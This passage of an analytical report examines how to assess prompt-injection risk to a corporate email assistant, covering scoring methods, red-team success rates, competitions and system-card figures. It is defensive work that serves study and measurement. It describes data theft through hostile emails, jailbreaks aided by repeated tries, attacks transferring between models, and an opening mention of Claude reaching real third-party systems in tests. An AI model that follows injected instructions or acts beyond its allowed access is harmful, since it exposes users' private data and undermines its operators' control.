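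Similar incidents with different causes need separate entries. Anthropic has described four earlier tests in which Claude gained access to real third-party systems. Those attacks succeeded where AISI's agent failed, but Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, and a configuration error had connected it anyway. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complains that people have lumped such incidents together despite their different causes. The one failure he sees in all of them is that nobody was monitoring the tests.

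### "No attacks seen, so low risk"

Nobody has reported a theft through an assistant like the team's mail assistant. This is a reason to think the risk is low, but how strong a reason depends on how easy such thefts are to notice. If they were common and easy to notice, someone would probably have reported one.

Suppose the team starts with a 50 percent estimate that criminals attacked its assistant this year, and believes it would have noticed an attack only 10 percent of the time. Among 1,000 companies in the same position, criminals would attack 500, and 50 of those would notice. The other 450 would have nothing to report, and neither would the 500 companies that were not attacked. So of the 950 companies with nothing to report, 450, or about 47 percent, would have been attacked. Noticing no attacks for a year should therefore lower the team's estimate by less than three points.

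If *p* is the initial estimate of the probability that an attack has occurred, and *d* is the chance of noticing an attack if there was one, the estimate after noticing none is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). With a 90 percent chance of noticing, an initial estimate of 50 percent would fall to about 9 percent.

Waiting longer helps only if the team has a realistic chance of noticing attacks. If attacks would continue every month, and each month brought an independent 10 percent chance of noticing them, twelve quiet months would lower the estimate from 50 percent to about 22 percent. But a company that keeps no record of what its assistant reads and sends will miss thefts every month for the same reason. Its chance of noticing them stays close to zero, so the estimate stays near 50 percent however long the team waits.

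The team could measure its chance of noticing an attack by having testers send the assistant 20 harmless imitations of hostile emails without warning the people who monitor it. If those people noticed two, the best estimate would be 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence range of roughly 1 to 32 percent. Even at 32 percent, noticing no attacks would lower the team's estimated probability of an attack only to about 41 percent. Real attackers may be harder to spot than colleagues, so the true chance of noticing them could be lower than the test suggests.

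Reports of attacks should be weighed the same way as silence, because some are false, as in the PromptLock case. If 10 of the 500 companies that faced no attack mistakenly reported one, then 50 of the 60 reports would be true, and a report would raise the estimate to 83 percent. If false reports were as frequent as true ones, a report would not change the estimate.

Attacks can also go unreported because the people involved don't want to disclose them. Segal points out that an employee who ran malware during a job interview has a reason to hide it, because reporting it means telling their employer about the job search. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance. Companies also have reasons not to disclose attacks, and an investigator may attribute a theft to stolen credentials without asking how the thief obtained them.

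A lack of observed attacks is much stronger evidence when someone has searched where they would appear. Khodayari and colleagues examined 1.2 billion addresses and found 13 injections aimed at data theft. They call this count a lower bound because their method would miss disguised text, text in most languages other than English, and hostile text that pages show only to AI agents. Still, the count is good evidence that openly worded attempts at data theft were rare on public web pages in October 2025. The mail assistant's team can reasonably lower its estimate for attacks that arrive through such pages.

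It cannot do the same for email, because a scan of the public web can't find messages in private inboxes. A low count from 2025 also doesn't guarantee a low count now. Google says past attempts were crude partly because of cost and partly because the AI systems under attack had limited abilities, and it expects both to change. Until the company has its own logs, the absence of reported thefts by email should barely change its estimate.

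## Turning evidence of feasibility into a risk score

The mail assistant's team has good reason to treat file theft as feasible, but almost no evidence about how often criminals attempt it. The team still has to rank this threat against others, and most organizations do that with a score that combines likelihood and impact. Changing the scoring method can change the ranking as much as new evidence would.

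### Two likelihoods and several ways to combine them

NIST's 2012 risk guide, *Special Publication 800-30*, has assessors rate how likely an adversary is to initiate an attack and how likely the attack is to cause harm once it has begun. Each rating runs from very low to very high, with matching values of 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10. NIST suggests five rules for combining the two ratings into an overall likelihood, and its example table amounts to a sixth. Each organization chooses a rule based on its attitude to risk and uncertainty, but NIST asks it to make the rule explicit.

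Suppose the team rates initiation low (2) because nobody has reported such a theft, and harm high (8) because the assistant reads hostile text, can access private files and can send data out.

| Rule | Overall likelihood | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of the two ratings | High (8) | The more worrying rating should decide |
| Minimum of the two ratings | Low (2) | The less worrying rating should decide |
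| Initiation only | Low (2) | Every attack that begins will cause harm |
| Harm only | High (8) | Adversaries will try anything that could work |
| Average with equal weights | Moderate (5) | A low rating offsets a high one |
| NIST's example table | Moderate | The result depends on the pair of levels |

The same evidence therefore puts the threat near the top, middle or bottom of the list, depending on the team's scoring rule. If the team doesn't state that rule, readers can't tell whether a "moderate" rating reflects the evidence or how the team calculated the score.

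If the ratings were probabilities, the team would not have this freedom. The probability that an attack both begins and causes harm is the probability that it begins multiplied by the probability that it then causes harm, so it cannot exceed either one. A 12 percent chance of an attempt and an 88 percent chance of harm from that attempt give about 11 percent. The maximum and the average both exceed the smaller rating whenever the two differ, and NIST's example table does so in 14 of its 25 cells. NIST avoids the contradiction by defining likelihood as a score that assessors assign from evidence and judgement, rather than as a statistical quantity. That defence is fair, but a manager who reads "moderate likelihood" will probably still take it as a probability.

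For hostile emails, the harm-only rule seems the most defensible. The low rating for initiation is mostly a guess, because the company would probably not notice a theft, whereas the team can test whether an email causes harm. The resulting score contains no information about attempts, so the team should not rank it against scores that do.

### Six factors and a mean

Nassi and colleagues, who demonstrated the attacks on Gemini assistants, also scored them. They adapted their method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. Each attack receives 0 to 3 points on each of six factors, with more points for an easier attack. The table applies their definitions to the theft of a user's emails. The last column shows their scores assuming Google had added a set of controls.

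| Factor | 3 points | 0 points | Email theft | With controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or smartphone | Tools that only threat actors own | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | A minor understanding of computers | A group of data scientists | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | About once a year | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | Nothing, or public information | The assistant's implementation | 2 | 0 |
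| Preparation time | Less than a day | Up to a year | 3 | 0 |
| User interaction | None | Extensive | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | | | 2.50 | 1.17 |

The mean determines a likelihood band. A mean below 0.6 is "very unlikely", and the next three bands end at 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. Anything from 2.4 up is "very likely", so the email theft falls in the top band. Impact is the highest of four separate ratings, for financial, operational, safety and privacy damage. Nassi and colleagues rate the loss of emails as critical for privacy. The risk matrix then combines likelihood and impact:

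| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

The email theft scores as a critical risk. The paper's table sometimes rates attacks as slightly easier than the paper's definitions imply. It gives phishing 3 points for knowledge, for example, although the attacker needs the victim's email address, which the definitions score as 2. The extra point would not move any of the 14 threats into another band.

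Taking the mean is a more serious weakness because easy factors can outweigh an obstacle that might stop the attack altogether. An attack that required secret details of how Google built the assistant, but was otherwise as easy as possible, would score 0 for knowledge and 3 for everything else, a mean of 2.5. The method would rate it "very likely" even if nobody outside Google had those details.

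### Ease of attack under the name of likelihood

All six factors measure how easy an attack is, not whether anyone wants to carry it out. Nassi and colleagues describe people with motives, such as a burglar, a suspicious spouse or an obsessive fan, but these motives do not affect the score. The paper's method section labels the score "Likelihood/Practicality", and "practicality" is the more accurate word.

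The standard they adapted, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), uses the term "attack feasibility", defined as the ease of carrying out an attack path. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on the cameras of autonomous vehicles, applies the same standard and keeps the term. In NIST's terms, the Gemini score is close to the harm-only rule, which assumes that adversaries will attempt whatever works. This assumption may be a sensible precaution, but a reader who sees "very likely" cannot tell that the researchers made it.

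The arithmetic also differs from the standard's. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) gives the standard's example values, which score difficulty on five factors: time, expertise, knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment. The assessor adds the points, and a total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The points rise unevenly. For example, an attack that takes up to a month gets 4 points for time, while one that takes up to six months gets 17.

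This scale can give the same attack very different ratings, depending on whether somebody else has already developed it. Aim Labs spent about three months working out how to attack Copilot. An attack that took an expert team three months, but no secret information or special equipment, would score 17 points for time and 6 for expertise, and the total of 23 means low feasibility. If a criminal with ordinary technical skills could reuse a published version of such an attack within a day, it would score 3 points, which means high feasibility.

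Breier and Hou found the same problem with physical attacks on car electronics. One attack, which uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a check on a vehicle's software, received all four feasibility ratings. The first attacker to develop the method scored 27, or very low feasibility, while people who copied it scored from 11 to 21, depending on their access to the equipment. Breier and Hou recommend scoring an attack for someone who reproduces it, unless there is evidence that each attacker must repeat the difficult work. This is also a good default for prompt injection, because instructions are easy to copy, but it could overstate the danger if the vendor's fix has stopped the published version from working.

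The standard also offers a simpler method, based only on how an attacker reaches the target. Every attack over a network gets a high feasibility rating, and every attack that needs physical access gets a very low one. The mail assistant's rating would therefore stay high whatever controls the company installed, so the team could not use it to compare them.

### Checking the 73 percent

Nassi and colleagues report that 73 percent of the threats they analyzed pose a high-to-critical risk. Their text lists four critical threats, two very high and four high, which is 10 of 14, or 71 percent. The difference probably comes from the paper's table, where video streaming has two rows because the researchers demonstrated it on two assistants. Counting both rows gives 11 of 15, or 73 percent.

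The table also rates the safety impact of downloading a file as moderate but the overall impact as minor, which is inconsistent because the overall rating should be the highest of the four. With a moderate overall impact, the threat's risk would be high, and the share would be 11 of 14, or 79 percent.

None of these corrections changes the paper's conclusion much. The percentage also depends on how the researchers divided up the threats, which matters more. For example, they count switching on a boiler and switching on lights separately, and combining them would make the share 9 of 13, or 69 percent. Thirteen of the 14 threats also have the same likelihood band, so differences in impact decide almost the whole ranking. The 73 percent describes a list of scenarios, not a user's chance of serious harm.

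### How one point changes the risk with controls

Nassi and colleagues then estimated the residual risk with five controls in place. These controls require user confirmation for actions that involve outside data, compare what the assistant does with and without that data, isolate agents from one another, check agents' inputs and outputs, and limit chains of actions.

They judged that to get past this combination, an attacker would need expertise in AI, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the controls and several months of preparation. The attack could still happen at any time and would still depend on ordinary user behaviour. The mean is therefore (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2)/6, or 1.17, which is "unlikely". Critical-impact and severe-impact threats both become medium risks, and none of the 14 threats remains above medium.

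The result is barely inside its band. One more point on any factor would raise the mean to 8/6, or 1.33, which is "moderately likely". Reducing the time an attacker needs from several months to three weeks would be enough. A critical-impact threat would then move from medium to high risk. Because the researchers gave every threat the same six scores, all six medium risks would become high, and the share of high-to-critical risks would rise from zero to 43 percent.

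The researchers based these scores on reasoning about what an attacker would need, without testing attacks on the five controls, and some of the reasoning is hard to accept without a test. They list only one control, the limit on chains of actions, as relevant to the misuse of an agent's own tools, yet they give this class of threat the same score as classes for which all five are relevant. The assumption about graphics processors also deserves scrutiny, since the paper's main argument is that industry wrongly expects attackers to need expensive equipment and specialist knowledge. The controls may well make both necessary, but that claim about their effectiveness needs its own evidence.

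Breier and Hou argue that a low feasibility rating amounts to a claim that the target resists attack, whether or not anyone has checked. For attack steps that call for evidence, they give no credit for resistance until the evidence exists, and a description of how a countermeasure works does not count. They cite a protection against laser attacks that failed because it detected only single errors, while a laser typically causes several at once. Under Breier and Hou's rule, the likelihood bands in the Gemini study would have stayed where they were until somebody tested the controls. The rule is strict and would probably make some good controls look useless for a while, but it gives the product's owner a reason to test them, whereas an optimistic estimate discourages testing.

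### Feasibility from evidence about controls

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, try to remove some of this judgement. An assessor inspects files the project already produces, such as configuration settings and security scan reports, and scores 62 controls from 0 to 3. Fixed rules then turn those scores into a feasibility level for each attack technique in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue.

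The rules first rate the strength of each defence that ATLAS lists against a technique, then use those ratings to score the technique's feasibility. Each defence depends on certain controls. The weakest mandatory control limits the defence's strength, and where controls are alternatives to one another, only the strongest counts. The framework then divides the defences into core and optional ones. If any core defence is missing, the technique receives 3, the highest feasibility. It receives 0 only if every core defence has full strength and every optional one is at least fairly strong.

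Under this method, a good control cannot make up for a missing one, as it could in a mean. If an approved list of websites were a core defence for the mail assistant and the company had no such list, the theft would score 3 however good the mail filter was.

Huang and colleagues state that feasibility "is not a probability, likelihood, or forecast of incident frequency". Their framework assumes that an adversary with the right access may try repeatedly, but does not model whether anyone will. Its output is therefore less ambitious than the Gemini study's and much easier to interpret.

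People still have to judge which controls represent each defence, which defences are core and what earns each score. Huang and colleagues record these decisions in a versioned policy so that a second assessor can repeat the calculation or challenge a particular choice. They also used a program to verify four properties of the rules in 302 separate checks, including that stronger controls can never increase feasibility. The checks show that the rules are consistent with one another, but they don't test whether the rules match what attackers can do.

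The main experiment has the same limitation. Huang and colleagues took five open-source projects, raised the scores of a chosen set of controls to the maximum on paper, and reran the rules. In KServe, a tool for running AI models, the number of techniques with a feasibility of 0 rose from two to nine. The worst ratings did not change, because some core defences outside the chosen set were still missing. To check that the scores responded to real changes, the researchers also added an inventory of software components and automatic security scans to copies of projects. Neither test measured whether attacks became harder. A well-documented list of permitted websites could receive the maximum score and still have the kind of gap that EchoLeak exploited.

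### Models that estimate attempts and losses

The most ambitious methods estimate the missing quantities directly. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of attacks in which criminals or governments use AI. Each model calculates an expected loss per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. The same structure also suits attacks on AI products, which these models don't cover.

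In an invented example, if two criminal groups each attack the mail assistant five times a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs $1 million, the expected loss is $1 million a year. Unlike a position in a risk matrix, this figure has a meaning outside the method that produced it, so the company can compare it with the cost of a control.

The expected loss is also extremely uncertain. At $1 million per successful attempt, it lies between $10,000 and $30 million if the total number of attempts could be anywhere from 1 to 100 and the success rate anywhere from 1 to 30 percent. Murray and colleagues handle this uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each quantity from the range an expert considers plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The resulting distribution shows how often the loss would be small, moderate or enormous.

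The ranges come from experts because data on attempts are scarce. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the procedure. Experts receive background information such as past incidents, then give a best guess and a confidence interval for each quantity, in a format meant to reduce overconfidence. For one of the nine models, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between. Their estimates of how much AI would help attackers varied far more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the probability of success. Expert estimates are therefore weakest on attempts and damage, and the mail assistant's team also has the least evidence on these.

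The researchers also used language models to simulate experts, since panels of people are slow and expensive. The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of the other quantities were often much lower, and their answers showed less uncertainty overall. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate such simulations, cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings correlated only moderately with people's. Even close agreement with human experts would be limited reassurance, because nobody knows how accurate the experts are on these questions.

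AI increased the total risk in seven of the nine models, but Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

### The case for and against numbers

They still argue for publishing numbers, because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. Two people may both call an attack "likely" and never find out that one means 30 percent and the other 90. If they have to state the number of attempts and the success rate separately, they can see which estimate they disagree on, and someone can look for evidence on that point. NIST adds that numbers are the best basis for comparing costs and benefits. Verbal scales usually have too few levels to rank a long list of threats, and experts can apply them very differently.

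The case against numerical scores is that they look more exact than the evidence behind them. NIST warns that rigour suffers when assessors bury subjective judgements inside a calculation, and that people may not know whether a difference between two results is meaningful. The Gemini scores illustrate both problems. A one-point change in the judgement of one factor raises a score from 1.17 to 1.33, and the risk from medium to high. Estimates can also be wrong in a predictable direction. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicized failure. A panel meeting the week after the Binance theft would probably have overestimated how often thieves use a company's own AI tools.

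Most of these objections apply to words as well. The Gemini study's rating of "unlikely" rests on the same six judgements as its figure of 1.17, and a reader who saw only the word could not tell how close the result was to the next band. The best reason to avoid numbers is that a careful estimate takes expert time and may not change what the company does. A full simulation would be hard to justify for the mail assistant while the number of attempts is almost entirely a guess.

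A short record would be more useful to the team than a single score. In it, the team could rate feasibility as high, give the evidence and date for that rating, and note that the company has no usable data on attempts. The team could then give the overall likelihood as low to high, depending on the rule for combining factor scores, and name the rule it used for its ranking. If changing the rule or one factor score moves the threat past others on the list, the team's evidence does not settle their order.

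## What red-team results can and cannot support

The mail assistant's team can replace some guesses in its risk scores by having people attack the assistant. Companies use "red teaming" loosely for several activities that differ in goal, access and result. The last column of the table lists the claim in a threat-model entry that each kind of result supports best.

| Activity | Goal | Usual access | Result | Best supports |
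|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Find ways to cause a stated harm | Whatever the owner agrees to, often generous | Examples of failures and how they happened | Possibility, and feasibility if the access is realistic |
| Penetration test | Find exploitable weaknesses in a defined set of systems | An outsider's or employee's, within an agreed scope and period | A list of weaknesses to fix | Feasibility |
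| Benchmark test | Compare models or versions on the same attacks | A model in a test environment | A success rate | Possibility |
| Bug bounty | Pay outsiders to report flaws in a live product | An ordinary user's | Confirmed flaws, usually with no count of failed attempts | Feasibility |
| Public competition | Collect many attacks from many people | A simulated product, often with information that criminals lack | A collection of attacks and a success rate | Possibility |

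These activities do not support the attempt claim, because the attackers have permission and are often competing for a prize. They only partly support the harm claim, by showing which files or actions an attacker could reach. They support the mitigation claim only if the testers run comparable attacks with and without the control.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe one traditional use of red teaming as an "existence proof", for which one successful attack is enough. Most of the difficulties begin when someone turns the results into a percentage and compares it with another.

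### What an attack success rate counts

Suppose testers pursue *n* goals, such as obtaining a particular contract, and make up to *K* attempts at each. The success rate per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. The success rate per goal is the number of goals reached at least once, divided by *n*. Researchers use "attack success rate" for both.

A red-team success rate can vary greatly depending on whether it is calculated per attempt, per submission, or per scenario. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, in which participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times. They therefore succeeded in 3.2 percent of attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest,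 only 0.5 percent of attempts succeeded, but attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35 percent. The per-attempt rate matters more to a company that expects a single careless attacker, while the per-scenario rate matters more to one that expects persistent attackers.

An attack's chance of succeeding at least once depends on its success rate per try and the number of tries. If each try independently has probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If an attacker repeatedly sends the same hostile email, and it has a 1 percent chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent over 10 tries and 63 percent over 100.

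This formula assumes that every goal has the same chance of success per attempt. If attempts at one goal in a hundred always succeed and attempts at the other 99 always fail, the average is still 1 percent per attempt, but 100 attempts at each goal would achieve only 1 percent of the goals, not the 63 percent the formula gives. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the average alone, so the report should include the results for each goal.

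Comparisons of jailbreak methods often ignore how many tries each method gets. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported an 89 percent success rate for its new jailbreak method and 31 percent for an older one. The new method had 392 tries at each harmful request, while the older method had one. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 harmful requests to a Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers set high. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. Much of an elaborate attack's apparent advantage may therefore come from repeated tries.

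An attacker's budget also includes computation, not just the number of attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that two attacks that produce the same number of responses can need very different amounts of it. Their results also show how much the set-up can matter. On one model, a method that rewrites requests led a method based on fictional scenes by 32 percentage points, but trailed it by 50 after the researchers changed the number of responses and the way the rewriting method searched.

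### Who decides that an attack succeeded

A person or program has to grade each attempt. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a harmful request into a language that is rare in the model's training data. One grader counted an attempt as a success whenever the response contained no typical refusal phrases, which gave a success rate of 96.0 percent. A second grader, a language model that judged whether the answer was specific and convincing, gave a rate of 2.7 percent. On one of the three target models, 31 of the 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English. The keyword grader clearly misgraded those, but the study did not check the second grader against human judgements.

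Even a good grader can distort a low attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of real successes that the grader recognizes, and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true rate is 0.5 percent, a grader that recognizes 90 percent of successes and miscounts 1 percent of failures would report about 1.4 percent, nearly three times the true rate. The error grows with repeated tries. If no attack ever works and the grader's errors are independent, the same grader would still record at least one success in 100 tries on 63 percent of goals.

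Organizers also have to decide which wins to count. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) analyses a contest between attackers and defenders with 18,422 recorded battles. Attackers won 23 percent of them by the original count. The figure falls to 20 percent when 838 battles in which the paper attributes the win to infrastructure are left out, and to 14 percent under stricter checks on what the attack achieved. A dispute over Claude Fable 5 was also about which attacks should count as successful. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined a researcher's examples of successful attacks and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already public.

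Before testing, the mail assistant's team has to decide whether to count an attack as successful when the assistant tries to load the attacker's link, or only when a file reaches an outside server. With a working list of approved websites, the assistant might often try the link without any file leaving the company.

### No successes in 300 tries

If testers send 300 hostile emails and none works, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below about 1 percent. If the true rate were 1 percent, 300 independent tries would all fail only about 5 percent of the time (0.99 to the 300th power is 0.049). In general, when every try fails, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of tries, which is known as the rule of three.

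The rule works well for random faults but is little help in judging the risk from an attacker who chooses the input. Suppose one wording in 10,000 fools the assistant every time. A tester who picks 300 wordings at random has a 97 percent chance of missing it, and the 1 percent limit is still accurate for random wordings. But an attacker who finds the right wording will succeed every time. Attackers also learn from failures, so their later tries are not a random sample of the testers' inputs.

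Repetition weakens the limit even without a clever attacker. If the 300 emails use 10 techniques, each worded 30 ways, and all the wordings of a technique succeed or fail together, the testers have effectively made only 10 tries. The limit then rises from 1 percent to about 26 percent.

In *APort Vault* (2026), participants tried to persuade a payment agent to send money to a recipient outside its policy, and the hardest of five levels carried a $5,000 prize. Nobody succeeded at that level during the live event, and the cleaned record contains 853 attacks on it. If those attacks were independent, the rule of three would limit the success rate to about 0.35 percent, but attacks within a session are unlikely to be independent. Participants made about four attacks per session across the contest, and if the hardest level followed that average, counting sessions instead would put the limit at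 about 1.4 percent. An automatic classifier sorted 69 percent of all the attacks into two categories, claims of authority and direct requests for a transfer. The result is good evidence that these participants, with these methods and this prize, could not beat the system, but it gives no limit on the success rate of a criminal who expects to gain millions.

### The large competitions

Gray Swan, a company that organizes attacks on AI systems, and the UK AI Security Institute ran the largest public competition to attack AI agents from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. More than 62,000 attempts, about 3.4 percent, succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly in every type of scenario tested. Llama 3.3 70B ranked last in Gray Swan's results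 by model, with 4,951 successful attacks in 76,228 chats.

The same paper gives average success rates of 5.7 percent for direct attacks, 27.1 percent for indirect prompt injection, and 12.7 percent overall. The overall figure does not match the 3.4 percent that the totals imply, so the paper must have weighted or counted the attempts differently. The gap between direct and indirect attacks matters more to the mail assistant's team, because the assistant's main threat arrives by email.

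The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a later Gray Swan competition, was smaller, with 464 participants and 13 models, but had a harder goal. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action without giving the user any sign of it. The overall success rate was 3.2 percent, close to that of the earlier competition. Because the models, scenarios and definition of success had all changed, the similar rates don't show whether agents became safer.

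Participants could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action to cause. The paper therefore calls its rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, which seems too strong. Participants' access does raise the rates, but they are averages over people with very different skills, and the paper notes that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence. An expert could well succeed more often than the average. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI agent can be compromised*, draws the safer conclusion that no model was immune, which requires only one genuine success per model.

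Both competitions tested whether attacks transfer from one model to another. In the earlier one, attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to beat the weaker ones. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou puts the share of attacks that transfer at 15 to 50 percent. After the later competition, the organizers reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models, including two that were not in the competition. The share that worked ranged from 2.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53 percent on Qwen3 VL 235B.

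These last figures include attacks that participants had originally developed against the target itself. For Opus 4.5, 2.5 percent is about 67 attacks. Participants had developed 44 attacks against Opus 4.5, and at least half of those worked again, so roughly a third or more of the 67 did not transfer from another model. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, excluding attacks discovered against the target cut the rate from 10.8 to 2.7 percent for Claude Opus and from 60.8 to 40.3 percent for Gemini, although the two calculations drew on different pools of attacks. A team that wants to know whether an attack developed against another model will work on its own should use the lower figures.

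Competitions can also have goals other than measurement. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) lists educating the wider community about indirect prompt injection as one reason for holding the contest. A contest can teach people well even if its success rate is useless for comparing products.

### Prompt-injection figures in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's 2026 cards contain unusually detailed results on prompt injection. The table gives figures reported by SuperAlign, Digital Applied (2026), and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

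| Model | Test conditions | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a computer's screen, safeguards off, 1 try | 17.8% | SuperAlign |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, 200 tries | 78.6% | SuperAlign |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, safeguards on, 200 tries | 57.1% | SuperAlign |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding with limited tools, safeguards on or off, 200 tries | 0% | SuperAlign |
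| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, 200 tries per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 tries | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

The screen-operating results show why every success rate should be reported with the number of tries. Quoting only the first row makes Opus 4.6 look more than four times as robust as quoting only the second. The results also show that the chance of success varies between scenarios. If it were 17.8 percent per try in every scenario, 200 tries would succeed in almost all of them, but every try apparently failed in more than a fifth. The percentages match 11 and 8 successes in 14 scenarios, which suggests a small test. If so, the apparent benefit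 of the safeguards is a difference of three scenarios.

In the coding rows, Opus 4.6 has a rate of 0 percent and the later Opus 4.8 has 2.09 percent. The newer model may be worse, but a stronger attacker or harder scenarios would produce the same pattern. Comparisons within one test, such as Opus 4.8 with Fable 5, are much more reliable.

For the browser agent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2.3 percent of scenarios. This assumes that the 129 scenarios are a fair sample of those an attacker would choose, which is doubtful for any fixed set. The result is impressive evidence of progress, but 129 scenarios cannot support The Decoder's suggestion that Opus 5 may have solved the problem.

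Better scores on external benchmarks also need to be read with caution. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan test. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 called that model the company's most robust to date on an external prompt-injection benchmark. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that worked on their models in its competitions, so that they can improve the models. Later models may therefore score well partly because they were trained on similar attacks. Such training would make them safer against those attacks, but their scores would overstate how well they resist new ones. The system card for Opus 4.8 lists separate tests for an external benchmark, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, and Anthropic is right to keep these separate.

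In a comparison from early 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published attack success rates for 1 to 200 tries, with and without safeguards, while OpenAI and Google published no such rates. Anthropic's high rate at 200 tries does not show that its models are easier to attack than theirs, because the unpublished rates could be just as high. VentureBeat also cites an outside test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in which the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3 percent to 78.5 percent when the attacker could continue the conversation.

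Newer figures are still being published, and a team that rents Fable 5.2 should start with the prompt injection section of Anthropic's November card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Even a figure for the right model may not describe the product built on it. *OpenART* (2026) tested 15 agent programs with five models each and found that the choice of agent program was strongly associated with attack success, even after accounting for the model and for how well the agent did ordinary work. Accounting for ordinary work matters because an agent that cannot finish a user's task may also be unable to finish an attacker's.

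For the mail assistant, a system card therefore supports the possibility claim and helps the company choose between models. The comparison with safeguards on and off is some evidence for a mitigation claim, but only about Anthropic's safeguards. None of these tests included the company's mail filter or its list of approved websites.

### Many attacks, or one attack many times

Vendors often report how many attacks their red teams found. In *PIPETTE* (November 2026), He, Wang and colleagues examined whether a larger collection of attacks is more useful. They used two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack two small models on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained each model on the successful attacks and tested it with three kinds of attack not used in the retraining.

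PISmith looked far better than RL-Hammer as an attacker on Qwen3-4B. It succeeded at least once on 69 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, compared with 33 percent and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks an attacker could still hijack after retraining, based on the worst result of the three attacks.

| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks |
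|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct behaviour | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, copying correct behaviour | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four cases, but only the first row shows a large difference. On Llama-8B the two collections were nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those rows hardly test the effect of size. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B on them. The study shows that adding thousands of attacks doesn't always improve a defence, but not that it usually weakens one.

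He and colleagues think the tools kept reusing a few techniques in new words. To test this, they had a language model describe how each attack worked, grouped the descriptions into techniques, and measured how well those techniques explained attacks from another source. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for RL-Hammer's attacks levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama-8B. PISmith's score stopped improving early or got slightly worse. A tool that rewarded new techniques reached about 0.60 and 0.77. The researchers designed both that tool and the score, so its high scores are weaker evidence than the early plateau of the other two.

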